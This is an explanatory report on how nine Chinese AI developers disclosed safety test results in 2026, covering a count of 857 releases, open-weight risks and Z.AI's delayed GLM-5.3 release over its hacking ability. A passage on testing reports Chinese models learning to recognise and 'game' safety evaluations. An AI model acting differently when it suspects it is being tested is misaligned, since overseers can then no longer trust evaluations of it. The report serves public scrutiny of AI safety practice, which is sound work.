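# Safety disclosure by nine Chinese AI companies in 2026

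## The nine companies and what a safety disclosure is

A safety disclosure is what an AI developer publishes about the harm its model might do and the tests it ran to assess that harm. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write software. When a developer connects them to tools such as a browser or a command line, they can also carry out long tasks on their own, and people then call them agents. The skills that make a model useful can also make it dangerous. For example, a model that can help a website's owner find security holes can also help a thief find them. Developers therefore use training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and they test whether these safeguards work. Companies differ greatly in how much of this testing they publish.

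The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese AI developers and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count treats each named model or model variant that a company makes available as one release.

### The companies

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large technology groups that had other businesses long before they built language models. The other five are start-ups. Z.AI is the international name of Zhipu (智谱), and Chinese reporting still uses the older name. For example, 新华网's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a round-up of AI news for November, credits the new GLM-5.4 model to 智谱.

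The last column of the table concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if the developer keeps them private and lets people use the model only through an app or a paid application programming interface (API).

| Company | What it is | Main model family in 2026 | Weights of the flagship, early December 2026 |
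|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing group | Qwen | Mixed: Qwen4-Max closed, its predecessor open |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin | Doubao | Unconfirmed; Doubao runs as ByteDance's own service |
| Tencent | Owner of WeChat, games publisher | Hy (Hunyuan) | Open: Hy4 |
| Baidu | Search engine company | Ernie | Mixed: Ernie 4.5 open, newest model unconfirmed |
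| DeepSeek | Start-up in Hangzhou | DeepSeek V4 | Open |
| Moonshot | Start-up | Kimi | Open as a family; newest version unconfirmed |
| Z.AI | Start-up, known in China as Zhipu | GLM | Open as a family; newest version unconfirmed |
| MiniMax | Start-up | M series | M4 closed for now, weights promised |
| StepFun | Start-up | Step | Unconfirmed; a developer of open models in 2025 |

Such a table becomes outdated quickly, as Alibaba's row shows. In August 2026 the company published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its Max line, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max but did not release the weights, Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba plans to release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models openly, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

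Tencent and MiniMax each launched a model and left the weights for later. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised weights and system cards "in the coming days". TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the weights arrived on 20 November. MiniMax put M4 on its own services on 4 December and gave no date for the weights, according to 凤凰网's daily news digest *MiniMax M4上线* (2026). The same digest notes that outside hosting companies run published DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM weights on servers in the United States and Europe. This is good evidence that weights for those three families are available, though a company can still hold back its newest model for a while.

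ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun are harder to classify as open or closed. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Baidu's chief executive was among China's loudest advocates of closed models until the company released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025. It lists all three companies among the Chinese developers pursuing open models, but the list dates from December 2025 and does not establish whether their flagship models a year later were open. ByteDance's reach is more certain. 高 (2026), in *科技要闻｜科技周回顾（11.2～11.6）*, cites an industry count of 419 million Doubao app users in September 2026, roughly one in three people on China's mobile internet.

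### What a developer can publish

The minimum safety disclosure is a developer's statement that it trained the model to be safe. Stan reported that, at the launch of Qwen4-Max, Alibaba said it had removed training data aimed at boosting attack skills and had added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This tells readers nothing about how the trained model behaves, though the statement may well be true and the measures may have worked.

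A developer goes a step further when it says it ran tests but gives no figures. Meta did this with Llama 4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared what eight developers had published about their flagship models of 2025. It found that Meta's document mentions expert-designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 could help malicious actors plan or carry out attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The document does not disclose how Meta ran those evaluations or how much they covered, so readers have to take the results on trust.

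A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, so other people can check a published score by giving the same model the same test. xAI published Grok 4's scores on several benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge too dangerous to test directly. But a score alone doesn't establish what level would be too high, and according to the Future of Life Institute, xAI did not place the model in any risk category.

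The fullest disclosure is a system card with dangerous-capability evaluations. A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, its limits and, sometimes, its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has twelve pages on biology alone. It reports tests of whether the model could help a person with little expertise through the core steps of making a biological threat, and separate tests of whether it could speed up the work of an advanced or state-scale programme. It also describes the tools the model had during testing, how human experts did on comparable tasks, and the scores at which Anthropic would conclude that a danger was present or absent. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 also connects its results to a decision to treat the model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry under the company's own risk framework. Even cards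 like these are incomplete, and Anthropic's reports no evaluations of chemical risk.

A document's name doesn't reliably show whether it contains safety findings. Meta's system card for Llama 4, for example, mentioned testing without giving details. Many developers instead put any safety findings in a technical report, which is a company's paper on how it built a model and how the model scored. In either document, the relevant content is a model-specific safety result, meaning a published finding about a named model's harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.) A result is at-launch if the developer publishes it on or before the day it releases the model.

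A risk policy does not fit on this scale, although newspapers tend to report it alongside disclosures that do. DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy commits the company to assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), it provides for evaluations of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work. These provisions all concern how DeepSeek will test its models. Such a policy can require a company to run many tests without giving the public any findings, and 凤凰网 remarked that it remains to be seen when DeepSeek will disclose any results.

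### Two kinds of test

A behavioural safety evaluation tests how a model responds to harmful, biased or private requests. A typical item might read: "Write a text message that looks as if it comes from my neighbour's bank, so that she sends me her password." The tester marks whether the model refuses or writes the message. 凤凰网 describes a large recent test of this type by the evaluation platform Arena. Arena picked 735 harmful requests, including hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real sessions with AI agents, and ran 15 open-weight models on them in a sealed-off environment. The models complied in about 15% of the runs, and the share rose when Arena tried again.

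A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm if it tried. For example, a tester might give the model a command line on an isolated computer, point it at a web server with a deliberate flaw, and tell it to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Security professionals call this a capture-the-flag challenge, and the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 report results on these challenges. In biology, the tester might instead describe a laboratory procedure that went wrong and ask the model to find the mistake.

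A refusal is usually a good result in a behavioural evaluation, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it hides the ability being measured. Some developers therefore run capability tests on a "helpful-only" variant of the model, which does not refuse. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request may still be very good at hacking, in which case a single working jailbreak is a serious matter, while a model that agrees to every request may lack the skill to do much damage. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek's policy draws a related distinction between a model that is able to deceive people and one that has the ability but no tendency to use it.

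A count of safety results is therefore not very informative by itself. A toxicity score and a biological-weapons evaluation each count as a result, and a company could publish toxicity scores for every model it makes without ever testing any of them for biological-weapons risk.

### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter the model and run it on their own machines, outside the developer's app or API. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that releasing the weights falls short of the strict definition of "open source" that many people argue for, since developers seldom share the training data and code as well. The weights are what matter for safety, because anyone with them has a working model.

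A developer cannot recall open weights once others have downloaded them. Suppose that a month after release a developer discovers that its model gives competent help with some kind of attack. If the model is closed, the developer can add a filter the same afternoon or switch the model off. If the weights are open, it can take down its own files and post a corrected version, but copies already downloaded will keep working as before. Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source of data shows how far open models have spread. As a partial indication, they report that models derived from Chinese ones made up 63% of all new derivative models in September 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A later correction to an original model does not change the derivatives already built on it. Whether the benefits of open release justify this risk is disputed.

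Open weights also change what a test result applies to. A hosted model usually sits behind filters on the developer's servers, and those filters do not come with the download, as 刘 explains in connection with DeepSeek's policy. A good score for the hosted service may therefore depend partly on protections that someone running the downloaded weights does not have. To address this, DeepSeek leaves out the service's protections when it tests any model it intends to open. It also requires separate approvals for the two channels, so clearance for the hosted service does not carry over to the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

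Some developers use a staged release, in which they offer a model through their own service first and publish the weights later, after further checks. This makes "at launch" ambiguous. Tencent announced Hy4 sixteen days before it released the weights, so a safety document published with the weights would have been on time for people who download the model but more than two weeks late for those already using it.

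### Tested, published, safe

Public argument about Chinese AI tends to conflate whether a company tested its model, whether it published what it found, and whether the model is safe. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be very little help in answering the others.

Publication is the easiest to establish, since anyone can check a company's model pages and reports. Testing is harder to establish because a company may test a model and not publish the findings. A detailed result is therefore good evidence that a test took place, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that none did. China Economic Review attaches this caveat to SemiAnalysis's count.

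Safety is the hardest to establish, and even an honest published result does not settle it, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its written reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

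Test scores can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. 凤凰网 summarises an OpenAI study in which six models did worse in a safety evaluation than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring, correctly or not, did change the results, though not always in the same direction.

Test results can also depend on who does the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that many leading models perform differently under independent checks than in their developers' own reports, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The gap varied by model, so readers cannot correct a company's figures by a standard amount.

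## SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis published its count on 8 October 2026 in *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, a study that also reviews Chinese AI rules and 102 texts by Chinese experts. According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on the Russian cybersecurity news site SecurityLab, the study concludes that safety regulation in China affects services already in use more than it affects how fast companies develop and release their most capable models. Reuters reported the count on 9 October, and other outlets then summarised the Reuters story.

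SemiAnalysis is a commercial firm that sells its research to subscribers, and it writes about competition between the United States and China in strong terms. In *No Red Flags*, a paid issue of the firm's newsletter, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that "The Intelligence War has begun". They also cite the firm's own data that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Outsiders who suspect such a firm of wanting a dramatic number can check this count more easily than most, because a company that has published a result SemiAnalysis missed only has to point to it. A handful of missed documents would barely change the share, which would reach 10% only if companies pointed to results for 55 more releases.

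### What counted as a result

The count covers models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, so it leaves out several autumn launches, including Qwen4-Max, Hy4 and MiniMax M4.

SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave specific results for a named model. ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the Reuters story, quotes the firm's definition, which covers every kind of model-specific safety result, from toxicity scores to tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, a company's report that its 32-billion-parameter model refused 1,900 of 2,000 harmful requests would count, but a statement that its new model family "passed rigorous safety testing" would not, because it contains no finding and names no particular model.

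A general risk policy such as DeepSeek's would not satisfy the rule, however thorough, but a single toxicity score is enough for a release to pass. The low total is more striking because the rule does not require anything as demanding as a full system card.

### The totals

SemiAnalysis sorted the releases into four groups.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
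| A safety claim without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A result known only from press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

Vague safety claims are also rare, as the two small groups in the middle show. SemiAnalysis found only ten releases where the company did what Meta did with Llama 4, mentioning tests but withholding the details. For most releases, it found no safety claim that it could connect to the model.

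The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, but they may have missed some, because a safety result can appear in an appendix to a technical report, on a model's download page or in a Chinese-language post that the company later moved. The number of releases without any safety disclosure is therefore at most 813 and may be somewhat lower. More releases, 826, lack a qualifying result, because the ten claims without figures and the three second-hand results also fail the rule.

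### When the results appeared

China Economic Review reports that nine of the 857 releases, or 1.1%, had a result available at or before launch. According to SecurityLab, another sixteen got one after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349.

Nine and sixteen make 25, which leaves six of the 31 results unaccounted for. SecurityLab does not explain the gap. Perhaps SemiAnalysis could not establish when those six results appeared, since companies sometimes edit a model's page without dating the change. The release date can also be uncertain when the weights come out after the hosted service, as they did with Hy4. Even if all six results appeared by launch, the at-launch total would rise only from nine to 15 of 857 releases, or 1.8%.

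A six-week delay matters most for an open-weight model, which people may have altered and built into products by then. But a document's date does not show when the company ran the test. Some of the sixteen companies' reports may describe tests that developers finished before launch but were slow to write up, while others may describe tests that began only later.

The cut-off date also makes recent models look a little worse than they will turn out to be. A model released after 4 August 2026 had less than 42 days to get a result before the count closed, so a company working at the median pace would have missed the deadline. The cut-off affects the measured delays too, because SemiAnalysis could measure a delay only once the result had appeared, and any results still to come for older models will have longer delays than the ones it observed. The true median is therefore probably above 42 days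 if many more results are coming, but there is little sign that they are, given how few appeared over the whole period.

### What the results were about

SecurityLab reports that only four of the nine documents published at launch described behavioural safety, and only three contained tests of capabilities for cyberattacks or biological harm. At least two therefore covered neither. Z.AI's document for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

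SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) with published tests covering cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes in ways they cannot stop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do publish reports of such tests, according to ПРАЙМ. The three documents on cyber or biological capabilities do not contradict this finding, because a document can cover one of those risks without covering all three. The finding is also more useful for judging the danger of severe harm than the 3.6% figure, which companies could raise by publishing toxicity scores alone.

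SecurityLab calls reasoning models, which companies train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, the most noticeable gap, with no published result for 93% of them. That figure does not show that companies disclose less about reasoning models than about other models. If it means that 7% of reasoning models have a published result, the share for all releases is lower, at 3.6%. If it instead means that SemiAnalysis found nothing of any kind for 93% of reasoning models, the comparable figure for all releases is slightly higher, at 94.9%. Reasoning models are still a concern because they tend to be more capable, so an untested one could do more harm.

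### The companies

The company figures are separate for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu and combined for the five start-ups. The last column below shows what each share would be if SemiAnalysis had found one more release with a result.

| Company | Releases | With a result | Share | Share with one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
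| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Baidu | 49 | 1 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun | 317 | 20 | 6.3% | 6.6% |

SemiAnalysis warns against reading this as a ranking, and the last column shows one reason to heed it. Baidu is behind Alibaba but would be ahead with one more result. Tencent comes last, but if it had published one technical report with separate safety scores for five sizes of the same model, it would have had 6 of 133, or 4.5%, and led the four large groups. It would be odd to conclude from that report alone that Tencent had gone from the worst of the four to the best.

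The shares also depend on how a company names its products. A developer that publishes one good safety report a year, on its flagship, would score 100% if it released only that model, but 10% if it also released nine smaller versions for phones and laptops. Alibaba, with 238 releases, is the most exposed to this effect, although a person who downloads one of its small models still has no safety result for that model.

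The count weights every result equally, so companies with the same number of results may have results of very different value. ByteDance's two results count for twice as much as Baidu's one, regardless of what the documents contain.

The difference between the start-ups and the large groups looks more reliable. The four large groups together disclosed 11 results for 540 releases, or 2.0%, and the start-ups disclosed results about three times as often. One document can supply results for several releases, so a few documents could account for much of this gap. If the releases were independent, a gap this large would seldom arise by chance. The start-ups' 20 results average four per company, but one or two companies might account for most of them.

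### Counting differently

A sceptic could object that the 3.6% is an artefact of how SemiAnalysis set up the count. The most obvious explanation is that Alibaba, which accounts for 28% of the releases, might be lowering the overall share. The rule for results might also be too strict. Finally, a release might be the wrong unit, since size variants of one model share most of their training and often a technical report. The table below recalculates the share under each objection.

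| Way of counting | With a result | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As SemiAnalysis counted | 31 releases | 857 | 3.6% |
| Without Alibaba | 24 releases | 619 | 3.9% |
| Including unquantified and second-hand claims | 44 releases | 857 | 5.1% |
| Families of four, results clustered together | 8 families | 214 | 3.7% |
| Families of four, each result in a different family | 31 families | 214 | 14.5% |

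Alibaba turns out to make hardly any difference. Accepting every unquantified claim and every press or investor account adds a point and a half.

Grouping the variants into families can change the share much more. The effect depends on how the 31 results are spread across families, which are assumed here, for illustration, to have four variants each. If a company that tests one variant usually publishes results for its siblings too, the results fall into about eight families and the share barely changes. If companies publish one result for the flagship and none for the smaller versions, the results belong to 31 different families and the share rises to 14.5%. The actual share for families of that size would lie between these two figures.

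This is a large range, but no plausible choice reverses the finding. In the more generous case, the share of families with a result grows in proportion to average family size, and families would need to average about fourteen variants for half of them to have a result. The at-launch figure also stays low. With four variants per family and the nine results in nine different families, it would be 4.2%.

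The count also gives a release from 2021 the same weight as one from the summer of 2026, so companies might have improved sharply in the last year without changing the total much. A separate share for 2026 would test that, but none of the three news summaries gives one. The total still limits how high that share could be. If, say, a third of the 857 releases came out in 2026 and all 31 results belonged to them, the share for 2026 would be 10.8%. It would be lower if any of the results came from the previous five years.

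SemiAnalysis's count gives every release equal weight, so it measures how often companies disclose results but gives little indication of how much of the public's AI use those results cover. A fairer measure might weight each release by its number of users or its capability. A single result for a model with hundreds of millions of users would then count for more than fifty results for models that few people download.

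### Tests that nobody published

Two news headlines turned SemiAnalysis's finding about what companies published into claims about how they behaved. ПРАЙМ's headline said that Chinese AI giants "hide the truth" about safety tests, and SecurityLab's said that China was throwing out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. The count supports neither claim. The headlines also give nearly opposite explanations of the same 813 releases, since the first implies that companies have test results and withhold them, while the second suggests that they ran no tests. SecurityLab's article later says that the finding does not mean developers skipped internal checks.

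The sixteen late results were published after launch day, so the absence of safety results at launch did not mean that none would appear. The count does not show why the remaining releases have no published results. A company might run safety tests to satisfy a regulator or a large customer and see no benefit in publishing the results. It might also worry that a poor score would embarrass it or that a detailed report would teach people how to get around its safeguards. Or it may not have tested the model at all. Different explanations quite likely apply to different releases.

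Disclosure would still matter even if the companies tested their models privately. People outside a company cannot check unpublished results, and anyone who downloads a model's weights has to decide how to use it without knowing what the developer found.

### A matching American count

SemiAnalysis covered nine Chinese companies, and no American total follows the same rules. Comparing the 3.6% with the long system cards of Anthropic or OpenAI therefore doesn't show that American companies disclose nearly thirty times as much. The usual comparison sets every model a Chinese company ever named against the flagships of the American companies best known for publishing tests.

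A comparable American count would have to start with a list of every named release from 2021 to 15 September 2026, including small models, minor updates and task-specific versions, many of which never get their own system card. It would also need to cover a similar range of developers, including Meta, xAI and large technology groups whose main business is not AI models. Counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be a bit like judging Chinese disclosure by the three Chinese companies that publish most.

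The researchers would then have to apply the same rule to each document. xAI's benchmark scores for Grok 4 would probably count as a result, although the company never said what score would be too high. Meta's description of its weapons tests for Llama 4 would count as a claim without figures, unless the same document gave other results. The hardest case is a system card that covers several models. If the researchers credit all of the models when only one has a score, they would be more generous than SemiAnalysis was.

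Such a count would very likely still favour the American companies, at least for frontier models, since the leading ones publish dangerous-capability tests that no Chinese developer has matched in full. But the gap between the two percentages could be much smaller than a comparison of the best documents suggests. A developer with 40 named releases and excellent system cards for only its six flagships would score 15%.

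### What the founders have said

SemiAnalysis also looked at which of the companies' founders have spoken about frontier safety. Such statements are weaker evidence than test results, but they may help explain why a company does or doesn't publish. In July 2026, Z.AI's founder, Tang Jie, publicly argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). He made the argument while Beijing was considering whether to restrict overseas access to China's best open models, and Z.AI's models were among those with published weights.

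Tang also wrote to staff that month about a two-year plan called "Touch High". 钛媒体's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* lists the letter's four priorities as long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, fully self-directed training and safety governance. Companies rarely list safety beside their main technical goals, and one that does has at least some reason to spend money on it. But self-directed training is in tension with safety governance, because a model that trains itself is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Chinese standards committee TC260 names recursive self-improvement in its latest framework on AI safety.

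Other Chinese leaders were discussing self-improvement openly by November, after the count had closed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea". Its author has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but do not yet expect AI far beyond it, and suspects that this shapes how they think about risk. If so, a founder can speak often about where AI is going and still see little need to publish tests for catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

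Tang's case for openness is also more about access to models than access to test results. Open weights let outside researchers run their own tests, which is an advantage over a closed model with no safety report. But researchers cannot learn from the weights what Z.AI found in its own tests, or whether those findings affected its decision to release the model.

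## Z.AI's safety results and the delayed release of GLM-5.3

SemiAnalysis found that Z.AI was the only one of the nine companies to have published a safety result every year since 2022. A single toxicity score a year would be enough to keep up that record, so it is better evidence of regular reporting than of thorough testing.

### From toxicity to hacking

Z.AI's early safety results covered what a model might write. Its 2022 paper on GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with downloadable weights, reported tests for social bias and toxic text. Its papers on the ChatGLM family in 2024 and GLM-4.5 in 2025 used SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as crime, mental health and privacy. Other people can easily repeat a test like this, but it mostly measures whether a model recognises the safe answer. A model may choose "suggest that she talks to a doctor" from four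 options and still give dangerous advice when someone in distress writes to it.

By early 2026 Z.AI was also publishing hacking scores, but as evidence of its model's capability rather than as safety results. Its model card for *GLM-5* lists CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks on software security flaws, alongside benchmarks for customer service and for running a simulated vending-machine business. The technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), promotes the model as the first with open weights to score 50 on a well-known index of general ability. Six months later, Z.AI cited hacking ability as a reason to delay a model's release.

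### The two-week delay

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI said it was delaying the weights because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

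Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but some customers could use the model at launch. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter post from launch day, says that subscribers to Z.AI's coding plan already had access and that the API would follow. Axios describes a tiered programme in which only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen add that Z.AI meant to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. These accounts are consistent if subscribers got the model with its safeguards on and the partners could use functions that the safeguards block.

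Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying a release of weights before. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Another company may still have delayed a release over safety without announcing it.

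Z.AI's plan resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. The main difference is that Z.AI planned to lift its restrictions after two weeks and let anyone download GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that Anthropic and OpenAI require for their most capable hacking models.

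A short delay can still be useful if defenders can use the model before attackers do. Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for weaknesses, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). But two weeks is not long to repair software. Security researchers commonly give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and users then have to install the update.

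### The hacking scores

Z.AI called its launch post "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by an Italian technology company, reports. The post attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training, because both models have the same base. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, repeats that explanation and adds that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". It gives these results:

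| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in code and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Develop working attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Complete attack tasks, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same, with more time | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

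(Reuters attributes the Claude figures to Mythos 5, where the card has Fable 5.)

The CyberGym score, which made the headlines, is a poor way to tell the models apart. GLM-5.3's lead over Claude is about eleven tasks out of 1,507, and Z.AI ran the test once, so the lead could easily be chance. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was close behind at 83.3%.

The attack test results are a much better reason for the delay. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and completed over three times as many ExploitGym tasks. Finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, but a criminal needs a working attack to break in. GLM-5.3 still failed 85% of the ExploitGym tasks, with six hours allowed for each, and completed only about half as many as the American models.

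Z.AI explains its methods in some detail. For all three tests, it restricted the model's internet access to a short list of sites needed to install basic tools. For CyberGym, it also removed the software's version history, where a model might look up the developers' fix for the flaw. In *GLM-5.3*, a follow-up article from September, noze rightly values these notes because they allow a third party to repeat the tests or dispute the results.

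One of the notes also complicates the comparison with other Chinese models. The two-hour limit on ExploitGym is adjusted for how many tokens (short pieces of text) each model normally produces per second. Z.AI used 115 for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. noze interprets this to mean that every model got the same number of tokens. The card's wording better fits a limit that let faster models write more, up to about 828,000 tokens for GLM-5.3 and 288,000 for Kimi K3. In that case, some of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3, 105 tasks to 36, comes from its speed. A real attacker would have the same advantage, so the test is still informative about risk.

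### Flaws in other people's software

Z.AI also opened a website listing flaws that its models had found. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the list had 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities worked on the project with Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and DarkNavy. Another partner was Xuanwu Lab, part of Z.AI's competitor Tencent.

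These findings are closer to real use than a benchmark, because nobody planted the flaws for the model to find. But they are an imprecise measure of GLM-5.3. Axios attributes them to Z.AI's GLM models in general, so earlier models may have found some of the flaws. The reports also differ on severity. Axios classes more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high, while ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 as medium-to-high risk. If ChinaTechNews is right, the number of serious flaws could be much lower.

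ChinaTechNews calls this work "red-teaming", which can be misleading because in AI safety the term usually means attacking a model to see whether its safeguards fail. Here the partners used the model to attack other software. The 2,436 flaws are therefore evidence of what GLM-5.3 and its predecessors can do for a skilled user, but not of how often the model would refuse to help a criminal.

### The safeguards and the missing tests

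Z.AI publicly said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. The company said it designed these safeguards to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing.

That distinction is difficult to draw in practice. A user might paste in server code and write, "I maintain this project. Please write an attack that proves the bug is real, so I can check that my patch works." This message could come from a maintainer or from an attacker who copied the code from a public website. Refusing it would block the people Z.AI wants to help, while complying could give an attacker a working exploit. A useful safety report would give the share of malicious requests that got through and the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards blocked.

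The model card has neither figure. It contains no refusal rates or jailbreak tests, and nothing on biological risk or loss of control. Reuters and Axios do not report any such results from the launch either. Z.AI may have run some of the missing tests privately. SemiAnalysis still rated Z.AI's document the closest of the Chinese ones to a proper evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

The lack of a biological evaluation is still a gap, even though Z.AI built GLM-5.3 mainly for programming. The card reports that the model scored 62.5% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many academic subjects. Kimi K3 scored 59.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 63.9%. A model with that much general knowledge may know a good deal about biology, and a high score on a hacking test does not show whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

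The card also has no findings from the two weeks of assessment, which Z.AI had said it would use to test and strengthen its controls. Readers cannot learn from it what the testers tried, what they broke or what the company changed. CAISI and Anthropic have tested GLM-5.3, but outside tests cannot show what Z.AI knew when it decided to publish the weights.

### Safety evaluation or advertisement

The GLM-5.3 results look a lot like advertising, because a developer that warns about its model's hacking skill also tells customers that the model is very good. The card lists the results in one table with ordinary programming benchmarks, next to competitors' scores, and sets no level at which the model would be too dangerous to release. Tang Jie, Z.AI's founder, promoted the model on X as "built to code" and "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA. The company also offered related services,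 including OpenVuln and new code-auditing functions for its programming tool, ZCode.

Axios reports that Z.AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.AI therefore trained for part of the ability that it later treated as a hazard. The word "emergent" in the launch post's title, however, adds to the impression that the hacking ability appeared unplanned as the model got better at programming. The two accounts are compatible if the training worked better than Z.AI expected, or if practice at finding flaws also taught the model to exploit them.

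There is still a good case for calling the document a safety evaluation. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure hacking ability, which could cause serious harm, and OpenAI and Anthropic also report hacking tests in their system cards. Z.AI published scores that were well behind those of its American competitors, along with the methods needed to check them. Most importantly, it connected the model's hacking ability to its decision to delay releasing the weights. A company interested only in publicity could have published the same scores and released the weights that afternoon, when attention was highest.

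The scores are best understood as a dangerous-capability evaluation for one kind of risk, which Z.AI also used as advertising. The release decision was weaker, because Z.AI set the date for the weights before the assessment was complete. noze quotes the launch post: "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". Perhaps Z.AI would have postponed the release again if the testers had found something alarming, as companies often miss their own deadlines. But it did not say publicly what sort of finding would have led it to do so, so outsiders can't tell whether it released the weights because GLM-5.3 had passed a test or only because two weeks had gone by.

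### The weights and their licence

Z.AI published the GLM-5.3 weights 11 to 14 days after launch. Their release is usually dated to August 28, but noze dates it to August 25.

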